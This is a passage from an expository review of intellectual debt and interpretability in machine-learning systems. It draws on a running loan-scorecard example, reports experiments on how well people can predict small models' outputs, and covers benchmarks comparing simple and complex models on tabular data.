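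Suppose the lender's designers intended every point on the scorecard to reflect the risk of non-payment. A new developer, who has to favour existing customers by Friday, gives them extra points under "average age of accounts". The points table looks much the same, but a loan officer who tells an applicant that her points reflect risk is now partly wrong. The developer broke the designers' rule without knowing it, and they are unaware of the change.

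*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) summarises a 1985 essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that the most important part of a program is the theory its programmers have of it. This theory is the knowledge that lets them explain what the program does, modify it and diagnose its failures. Naur believed that the theory isn't in the code and can't be expressed in documentation, and that a program dies when the team that holds the theory breaks up. The organisation can then consult the old team or throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch.

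Lehman and Ramil trust written records more and want developers to document the assumptions behind every change. Both views seem partly right about the loan system. A one-line note could preserve the reason for the rule about new branches. It's much harder to write down how an experienced analyst recognises that a proposed change will cause trouble, so a newcomer may have to learn this by working on the system.

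### The case for modularity

People can build an operating system without understanding every combination of its parts. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. Someone can therefore study one subsystem in detail and rely on a summary of the others.

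Parnas had turned a similar idea into a design method by 1972. Each module hides a decision that is likely to change, such as how it stores its data, and the rest of the program relies only on a stable interface. Developers can then rewrite a module's internals without anyone else having to learn about them. Five components connected in a chain have four interfaces to understand, compared with ten if every pair were connected.

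Kästner and colleagues illustrate the benefits with tax software. One component calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. A specification states each component's correct output for any input. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the developers know to repair the income component. The repair can reveal another existing bug, but it can't make a correct system incorrect. Most real specifications are informal or unwritten, but Kästner and colleagues argue that developers can in principle supply a specification when they need one.

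The scorecard works this way too, with the points table and the pass mark as its specification. If the document reader misreads a payslip, the scorecard still correctly scores the figure it receives. A loan officer can explain the scorecard exactly as she did before the lender added the reader, and she only needs to know that the income figure might be wrong. So adding functions doesn't have to make the existing parts harder to understand, as long as the boundaries between parts stay intact.

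### When learned components break the boundaries

The boundaries between components failed in the system that *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses to study how errors spread. The system captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists the objects it finds, with a confidence score for each. A language model writes 500 possible sentences from the list, without access to the photograph. A ranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

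The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence. The language model had written an odd sentence about the blender and placed that sentence 108th out of 500, but the ranker chose it. As Kästner and colleagues note, all three components contributed, so it's hard to say which one the developers should repair.

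Another caption put a teddy bear on top of a computer that wasn't in the photograph. The researchers corrected the detector's output by removing the computer and giving full confidence to the objects that were present. The caption then got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, though the detector had listed no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that a person in glasses was more plausible under the language model than a teddy bear in glasses.

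Nobody can write a full specification for the captioning system, because people disagree about what makes a good caption. Developers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the task. Even where an answer is clearly right or wrong, they expect a learned component to make some mistakes, so a single mistake doesn't prove that it needs repair. Other components may also learn to compensate for its usual mistakes and so come to depend on them.

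For example, suppose the lender's document reader misses overtime pay and reports incomes about 10 per cent too low. The lender refits the scorecard to these figures, so the new points table compensates for the missing income. An applicant who earns £30,000 appears to earn £27,000, gets 14 points for income and fails with a total of 58. Developers then fix the document reader. The same applicant now gets 16 points for income and passes with 60, although her finances haven't changed. The repair makes the document reader more accurate but leads the lender to approve people it had good reason to refuse.

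Someone can check the payslip reader's output by comparing it with the payslip. The fraud model is harder to check because the lender may never learn whether an applicant it refused was honest.

Sculley and colleagues at Google described several such problems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). *Entanglement* means that a learned model mixes its inputs, so developers can't change one input without affecting how the model uses the others. *Undeclared consumers* are people or programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If the lender's marketing team secretly used the credit scores to choose whom to offer a card, a new scorecard would change the mailing list too. *Feedback loops* arise when a model influences the data that developers later use to train it. The lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so an explanation of its next scorecard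 may have to include which applicants it rejected using the last one.

In *Maintainability Definition, Scoping, and Measurement for Machine Learning Systems*, Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues looked for tangled dependencies in ten popular machine-learning projects selected in July 2024. They counted how many other code files each file had links with. The average was about 15, and five projects averaged more than 9, a level earlier researchers had considered high. Code for training models averaged 18, and code that connects models to the rest of the software averaged 16, compared with 14 for code unrelated to machine learning.

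They then added links to data files and models, which raised the average by only 0.14 per cent, less than one would expect if most dependencies in these systems ran through data. However, their tool missed files whose names the program chooses while running. It also couldn't detect when a scorecard compensates for a reader's mistakes, because that dependency is in the numbers the scorecard learned. The researchers conclude that their results support earlier claims that machine-learning systems are more tangled than traditional ones, but they measured no traditional systems for comparison.

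Kästner and colleagues think developers can use remedies from ordinary software. They can isolate components to limit interactions, or decide in advance how to resolve conflicts. For example, when several components of a self-driving car suggest different speeds, developers can have the car use the lowest. The lender could adopt a similar rule that an objection from any component sends the application to a human reviewer. That one sentence would describe how the lender handles objections in all 32 combinations, though people might still struggle to explain why a component objected. If the lender instead trained another model to weigh the objections, it might make better decisions, but it could no longer describe how it handles objections so simply.

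### Intellectual debt and the price of a book

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, introduced the term *intellectual debt*. He mainly compares it to using medicines before anyone knows why they work. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but researchers didn't explain how it works until 1995. Zittrain accepts that some debts are worth taking on, and that it would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug because no one can explain it. But he argues that machine learning spreads this reliance on unexplained results to many new fields at once.

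Zittrain warns that people can't predict how a system will handle unusual cases if they have no theory of how it works. For example, students at MIT painted a model turtle so that Google's image classifier identified it as a rifle from every angle. Zittrain also worries that companies will be satisfied with useful answers and that fewer scientists will look for the reasons behind them. His third concern is that systems will use one another's outputs, which he illustrates with two booksellers who didn't use machine learning.

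In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheaper of two new copies of an ordinary book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. He watched the prices rise day after day and found that two simple rules fitted them:

- Seller A charged 0.9983 times seller B's price.
- Seller B charged 1.27059 times seller A's price.

Eisen guessed that A owned a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than B. B probably had no copy and planned to buy A's if a customer ordered one, so B charged enough to make a profit.

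Each time both sellers update, A's price is multiplied by 0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268, a rise of about 27 per cent. If A started at $100, it would charge about $127 after one round, $1,080 after ten and $1.7 million after 41. Prices rise without limit because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If B had charged only 0.1 per cent more than A, prices would have fallen slowly.

The combined behaviour is easy to explain and calculate. The sellers missed it because each apparently knew only one of the rules, and neither seems to have been watching the result. Eisen could work it out from outside because both sellers used fixed multipliers. It would probably have been much harder if each had used a learned pricing model with hundreds of inputs. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting models to be far less predictable than the booksellers. That is plausible, but this example is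 not evidence of how often they will go wrong.

### Who is concerned with the whole?

In *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, Neil Lawrence (2020) disagrees with Zittrain about where most intellectual debt comes from. Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who had led a team at Amazon, thinks developers can maintain a single model if they know what people use it for. They can monitor its performance, retrain it when the population changes, and test how its output responds to different inputs. He regards failing to do this as poor maintenance, and so as technical debt.

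Lawrence thinks intellectual debt comes mainly from how organisations divide work. Software companies break a complex task into simpler services and give each one to a team of perhaps four to ten people. Engineers call this "separation of concerns", but Lawrence objects that nobody is then looking after the overall system. Other teams can also use a service for purposes its builders never considered. A model that was fair and easy to explain in its original role may be neither in the new one, and its builders may not know about the new role.

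Many organisations cope by relying on one long-serving engineer, whom Lawrence calls Lancelot. Managers learn that changes fail unless Lancelot has approved them, so everyone starts asking him. He becomes overloaded and eventually loses track of the system himself.

The lender could easily end up in this position. Its scoring team can explain the scorecard, its fraud team can explain the fraud model, and another team looks after the document reader. When an ombudsman asks why the applicant was refused, each team can truthfully reply that its own component worked as intended. In his later lecture notes, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, Lawrence treats this as a failure of accountability in which the organisation can no longer explain why it took a decision or how to change the system safely.

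He is probably too optimistic about single models. Monitoring can reveal that a neural network has started to make more mistakes, but it doesn't show an applicant why the network refused her. The tests he recommends for individual decisions include simple approximations of the model near one case, which may not match the model closely. His argument is much stronger for the scorecard than for a language model that reads payslips. He also relies on experience in industry and doesn't measure how much debt comes from models and how much from the division of work. He proposes software that tracks how data moves between services, so that someone can see the whole system again.

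### Missing theories and outdated ones

Programmers now often have a language model write their code, which Ginac argues causes two kinds of ignorance. In *non-construction*, a programmer who is new to a system lets the model write each change and never forms a theory of how the system works. In *divergence*, a programmer has a good theory, but the system changes until the theory describes an older version.

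Ginac imagines an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment carries a unique key, and her code refuses to charge the same key twice. Over six months, a language model rewrites the surrounding code. She reviews and approves every change, and every test passes. Then customers complain of duplicate charges. She first inspects her duplicate check and finds that it works. One of the changes had moved the step that creates the key, so every retry now gets a new key and looks like a new payment. She quickly looked in the wrong place because she relied on what she knew about the code, whereas a newcomer would have no idea where to look.

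Naur's remedies don't help much here. The lender could consult the original team, but their knowledge may be out of date too. It could also throw away the code and have a language model rewrite it, which takes little work, but nobody would learn how the new code works. In Naur's time, people had to understand the problem to rewrite a program.

Ginac's framework depends on the claim that programmers learn less from reviewing a change than from working it out. A hurried review may teach less, but a careful reviewer who traced the key through the code would have updated her theory. Ginac supports non-construction with an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI assistance understood it less well. He has no comparable evidence for divergence.

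His proposed test, which no one has yet run, is to take away experienced programmers' AI tools and ask them to diagnose faults. He expects them to do well in code they worked out themselves and worse in code that changed without them, even after a reminder to check carefully. If the reminder closed the gap, inattention would be the better explanation. He also predicts that organisations that rely more on generated code will notice unfamiliar failures as quickly as others but take longer to diagnose them.

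## Experiments on how much complexity people can follow

Software engineers' accounts suggest that people lose track of a system as it grows, but don't show how much complexity is too much. Some researchers have tested how much people can follow by giving them a small model or a set of rules, varying its size or how much of it is visible, and asking them to predict what it will do. Most participants were members of the public doing paid tasks online, and few spent more than an hour on them.

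### Working out a model's output by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,000 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person had to work out the answers of three small models: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The models had two to five inputs, labelled only with letters so that nobody could use outside knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants followed a worksheet through every multiplication and addition to a yes/no answer. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, this time without space to redo the calculation.

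They analysed the 930 people who passed a basic addition check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Fewer than half the participants got both answers right, although logistic regression is considered easy to interpret. The lender's scorecard is probably easier, because these participants had to multiply decimals and then calculate an exponential.

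Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation required. In one of their decision trees, a case that ends after five branches takes 17 operations, and one that ends after ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. The abstract reports that accuracy also fell, but the results show a clear fall only for decision trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some people spent over half an hour on a network. No tree or regression needed that many operations, so the experiment can't show whether participants failed because of the length of the calculation or the type of model.

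The number of inputs matters too, but its effect depends on what people can see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two-input formula was:

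price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers also chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction, to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. People who could see the two-input formula came closest, while those who could see the eight-input formula did worst of the four groups, worse even than people who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result. The researchers hadn't planned in advance to single out the eight-input group, and the formula oddly subtracted money for each extra room, which may have confused people. Still, it seems a visible formula can help people predict a model's output when the formula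 is short and hinder them when it is longer.

### New concepts take more time than extra lines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which kind of complexity takes people the most effort to follow. They wrote rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, again so that participants couldn't use what they already knew. A rule might recommend vegetables for an alien that is calm when the weather is sunny. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed.

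The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of new concepts from one to five. A *new concept* is a combination of conditions that several rules share. The lender might define an "established customer" as someone with ten years' standing and at least 50 points, then use that name in other rules. It could also write out both conditions each time.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds per answer, medicines | Extra seconds per answer, meals |
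|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Repetition had no statistically significant effect, although designers of rule-based models often try to avoid it. The effect of length was less certain than that of concepts. By the p-values in the researchers' table, it was significant for medicines but not for meals, though their text states the reverse. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this work, reported that each extra line added more than three seconds. Each new concept still added more time than a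 line, but by a smaller margin.

The experimental design may explain part of the difficulty that concepts added. Participants had to work through all the concepts for every question, but they could skip any line that didn't apply. They also had no chance to get used to a concept, because each question concerned a different alien.

This may also explain why naming a concept slowed people down. A reader who sees "established customer" for the first time has to find the definition and then return to the rule. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmid and others, which found that intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster when they recognised them. So the result is evidence against giving newcomers unfamiliar terms, but much weaker evidence against dividing a system into named modules.

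None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people apparently dealt with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. Staff in a busy office who can't take an extra 24 seconds might therefore make mistakes with the same rules.

People also had trouble working out whether a recommendation would still hold if the inputs changed. This took them 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. The refused applicant who asks how to get approved is asking this kind of question.

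The averages describe people who were fairly good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed had probably rushed to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard.

### Visible workings can hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes, using apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The two-input formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1,516,000. It would have valued the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. A sensible person would probably doubt that two more bathrooms could nearly double the price of a one-bedroom home.

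In the first experiment, people who saw a formula corrected the model's prediction for an unusual apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices themselves before they knew there would be a model. People who then saw a formula were about as good at correcting the model's mistakes as people who didn't. The researchers suspected that the formula had previously distracted participants from the apartment itself. Alternatively, participants may have stuck too closely to their own guess of what the model would predict, since people who understood the formula had guessed a high figure.

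The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guessing step and used only the two-input model. The problem occurred again, so the guessing step can't have been its only cause. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates, and among those who saw it, a visible formula no longer made a significant difference.

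Distraction is a good explanation for this pattern, although the researchers didn't measure where people looked. The lender could have the same problem. For example, if a 20-year-old's application gives the average age of her accounts as 15 years, a loan officer busy checking that this earns full marks on the points table may not notice that the figure is almost certainly wrong. A simple alert about unusual applications might help the officer more than a clearer table.

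Seeing the formula did help the researchers find mistakes. They could read the $350,000 in it, so they knew that extra bathrooms would make the model's predictions wrong, and they designed the test apartments accordingly. Seeing how a model works may therefore be very useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one case after another.

The simple formula didn't make people rely on the model more, either. In the first experiment, people who saw it reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-input version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their final estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, and the difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment. The third experiment used a more direct measure of reliance:

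weight of advice = change in a person's estimate ÷ initial gap between that estimate and the model's

Someone who first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $700,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Participants would have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model's predictions.

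### Simple models that confuse their users

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with people who worked in the relevant fields, 168 in education and 168 in real estate. The education workers used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the real-estate workers used models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers trained the models on real records, with 33 variables for students and 20 for houses.

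Each participant used one supposedly interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one "black box", a random forest that combines many trees. Everyone received an overview that ranked each model's most important inputs. People also saw the tree's diagram or the regression's formula. For the random forest, some also saw a SHAP chart, while others saw only the overview. Participants then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the model's most important input overall.

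Bell and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on either task. Education workers predicted outputs best with the random forest and no chart, and real-estate workers with the random forest and a SHAP chart. People were worst at naming the most important input when they had a decision tree. Many chose the input in the tree's first question, even though the overview had ranked another input higher.

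The researchers also asked people how confusing they found each model. The education workers' answers imply the following rates:

| What education workers saw | Share who found it confusing |
|---|---|
| Random forest, overview only | 20% |
| Decision tree and its diagram | 27% |
| Random forest and a SHAP chart | 38% |
| Linear regression and its formula | 53% |

Confused people were much worse at predicting the output, unless they had only the overview. People who weren't confused did best, which suggests that extra information helps those who can use it and harms those who can't. But difficulty predicting the output may also have caused the confusion, since people who couldn't work out the answer would report being confused.

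The experiment is weak evidence that black boxes are as easy to explain as simple models. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The question about the most important input was also confusing, as Bell and colleagues admit, because it came with details of one student or house but asked about the model as a whole. And the random forest wasn't a complete black box, since everyone had a ranking of its inputs. The result seems to show that a short summary of a complex model can be about as useful for quick predictions as a full diagram of a simple one.

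People sometimes need more than a short summary to understand a system. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2013 study by Kulesza and others found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

### Explanations of language models

Nobody could work through a language model's computations by hand, so researchers instead test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

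*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model's own explanations help human participants and language model judges predict its behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature attributions put into words with reasons the model writes itself, both as explanations for changed inputs. The kind of task may also matter, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes research from 2025 in which explanations helped more with skill-based tasks than with knowledge-based ones.

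These comparisons concern the kind of explanation, whereas Lage and colleagues varied its length and the number of concepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaced human readers with "agent" models, training a separate agent on each type of explanation and comparing its predictions with those of an agent that had no explanations. It justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is. Agents may be good enough for ranking explanations of similar length, but they are a poor way to find out how long an explanation can be for human readers, because a language model can read ten pages in seconds without getting bored.

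### Short sessions and small models

The loan system with all five components is far more complex than anything these participants worked through. Slack and colleagues dropped a set of models with ten inputs because people in a pilot study took too long. Lage and colleagues' longest rule sets had ten lines, not counting definitions. The models in Bell and colleagues' experiment were larger, but people spent only about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey.

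The experiments also leave out most of what software engineers blame for lost understanding. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested testing the effect of how concepts in an explanation combine, as well as how many there are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used only formulas that add up their inputs, and Lage and colleagues didn't vary how concepts interacted. No participant in the four experiments had to predict the combined result of a scorecard, a fraud model and a set of overrides.

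Crowd workers may do worse than a lender's staff, who use the same system every day. People can learn a simple model quickly. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants who had seen the two-input formula for earlier apartments began to make estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction. The researchers think these participants had learned what the model added for each bathroom and square foot. A loan officer also has more at stake than the teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey, who had no connection with the students.

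But her experience is only useful while the system stays the same. None of the four experiments changed a model after people had learned it, and none followed one system through years of additions. A lender could test the effect of such changes by asking its loan officers to predict the system's results for the same 20 applications before and after it adds each component, and again a few months later.

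## Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same data

People make mistakes even with small models, so a lender has good reason to keep its models as small as it can. But many developers believe that simpler models are usually less accurate. If they're right, a lender that wants fewer bad loans may have to accept decisions that nobody can explain. Researchers have tested this belief by training simple and complex models on the same data and comparing their errors.

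### The case for a trade-off

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures among people who analyse data. Some assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a linear regression, and estimate its weights. Others treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture. He thought their approach often misled them, because a formula that fits nature badly gives a clear picture of the wrong mechanism.

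His main evidence for a trade-off came from comparing single decision trees with random forests, a method he had helped develop, in which perhaps 100 trees vote on the answer. These are some of the error rates he reported on cases the models hadn't seen:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
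| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, and one of them immediately recognised a district he already suspected of being slow. Nobody could read a forest that way when it combines the votes of 100 trees. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

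In its 2016 call for research on explainable AI, the research agency DARPA included a well-known chart that plots the performance of several kinds of model against their explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), wrote that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. They called the chart "notional", and its axes have no units. It illustrates the trade-off DARPA expected between performance and explainability, so it isn't evidence that the trade-off exists.

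### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She was writing mainly about *structured data*, or tables whose columns mean something to people, such as income or number of late payments. She argued that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared it carefully.

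She also thinks interpretability can increase accuracy. When her team predicted electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and retraining the model. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit, because everyone has to use the same data.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and has only three rules:

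1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

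The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, and a list of three rules gets 34 per cent of cases wrong while a list of ten gets 31 per cent wrong. Adding the penalties to the error rates gives 0.37 for the short list and 0.41 for the long one, so CORELS selects the short one. Finding the best list is generally hard, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

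This weakens Breiman's comparison, because his single trees came from an older method that adds one question at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. Rudin notes that such methods may use 200 conditions when five would be as accurate. Breiman's table therefore doesn't show how accurate the best small tree would have been.

But COMPAS is an odd example of a complex model, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules are good evidence that courts don't need a secret model. They are weaker evidence that a simple model can match a complex learned one, though Rudin cites other research in which both kinds predicted new arrests about equally well.

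### Explanations that must be wrong somewhere

Developers could also keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If a simple explanation matched the model on every input, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model.

Like Rao's theorem about short explanations, this doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, or whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. Rudin worries that if an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, the person reading it can't tell whether their case is in the 10 per cent where it doesn't.

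An explanation can also predict every output correctly and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data. ProPublica's model couldn't establish which inputs COMPAS used, though whether COMPAS treats people fairly is a separate question.

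### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin and others later argued against the trade-off using one of Breiman's own ideas. He noticed that very different models often have almost the same error on a dataset, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest.

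For example, suppose a lender has 30 possible inputs and wants a formula that uses five of them. It can choose from 142,506 combinations. Applicants can easily check ten of the inputs, such as their income and late payments, while the other 20 are obscure scores from data brokers. Only 252 of the combinations use nothing but the ten plain inputs. If the accurate combinations were scattered at random, the chance that at least one plain combination was accurate would be:

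1 − (1 − share of combinations that are accurate)^252

| Share that are accurate | Number that are accurate | Chance that a plain one is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 14,250 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | about 1,425 | 92% |
| 0.1% | about 143 | 22% |
| 0.01% | about 14 | 2.5% |

A larger Rashomon set makes it more likely that some accurate model is also easy to explain. The same is true of other kinds of simplicity, such as having few rules.

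Accurate models aren't scattered at random, however. The ten plain inputs might contain most of the useful information, or almost none. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) instead proves, roughly, that if every complex model has a simple one close to it, a large enough region of accurate models must contain a simple one.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed a certain percentage of their income, and the most accurate cut-off is 37.4 per cent. If every cut-off from 34 to 41 is nearly as accurate, the lender can use 35 or 40, which are easier to remember. Any range at least five points wide must include a multiple of five. But if only cut-offs between 36.5 and 38.5 are accurate enough, the lender can't use a multiple of five.

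The whole Rashomon set is hard to measure for a realistic range of models. A developer can instead train several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they perform similarly, that suggests the set is large. Models that make predictions about loans and illnesses often do perform similarly, probably because the data leave out much of what matters. For example, a loan application can't show who will lose their job next year, which limits simple and complex models alike.

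The Rashomon effect also makes explanations less stable. Breiman found that removing 2 or 3 per cent of the data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. If the lender refits its model each year, it might tell one refused applicant that her debts were the main problem, and tell a similar applicant a year later that the main problem was late payments. Both explanations could describe their models correctly, and neither model would be more accurate than the other.

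### What recent benchmarks found

Most recent comparisons on tables of data include *generalised additive models*, or GAMs. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, and people can read the curve as a chart. The lender's scorecard works much the same way. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees and may add terms for pairs of inputs.

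Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, concluded that there is no strict trade-off on this kind of data. They compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, searching extensively for good settings for each model over 68,500 runs in total. The common models included linear models, decision trees and five black boxes, among them random forests and neural networks.

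Even with "no strict trade-off", there can be a gap on average, and there was one in a larger benchmark. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models with chess-style Elo ratings. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of comparisons, and a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000 by definition. According to *TabFM* (2026), the benchmark has 51 datasets. The last column below shows the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the best method on each dataset replaced it.

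| Model | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, which adds up many trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| EBM with default settings | 1,202 | 16.0% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

These are averages of several tuned versions of each model, except in the row for default settings. The ratings imply that RealMLP would beat the EBM about 83 per cent of the time, but it may win by very little. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a dataset where the best method had an AUC of 0.900, the errors in the table would correspond to about 0.893 for RealMLP, 0.883 for the EBM and 0.856 for the linear model. Most of the linear model's loss therefore comes from its restriction to straight lines. An EBM with default settings rates 202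 points above a default random forest, the method Breiman gave an A+ for prediction.

The best opaque models have improved since then. *Tabular foundation models* are large networks, trained on many tables, that can make predictions about a new table without further training. They hold the top places on the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that calculates each prediction as a weighted average of known cases and displays the weights. Its accuracy was within 0.2 per cent of an ordinary foundation model's on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see from the weights which past borrowers counted most, but not why the network treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

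Averages also don't show how much results differ between datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no gap between models that screened people for heart disease. The EBM scored 0.8430 and a foundation model scored 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

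*XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another method that adds up many trees, scored 0.716. On a second, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. A developer who tried only logistic regression there would have greatly overestimated how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. On a third, both simple models scored well below XGBoost, at 0.224 and 0.448 against 0.638.

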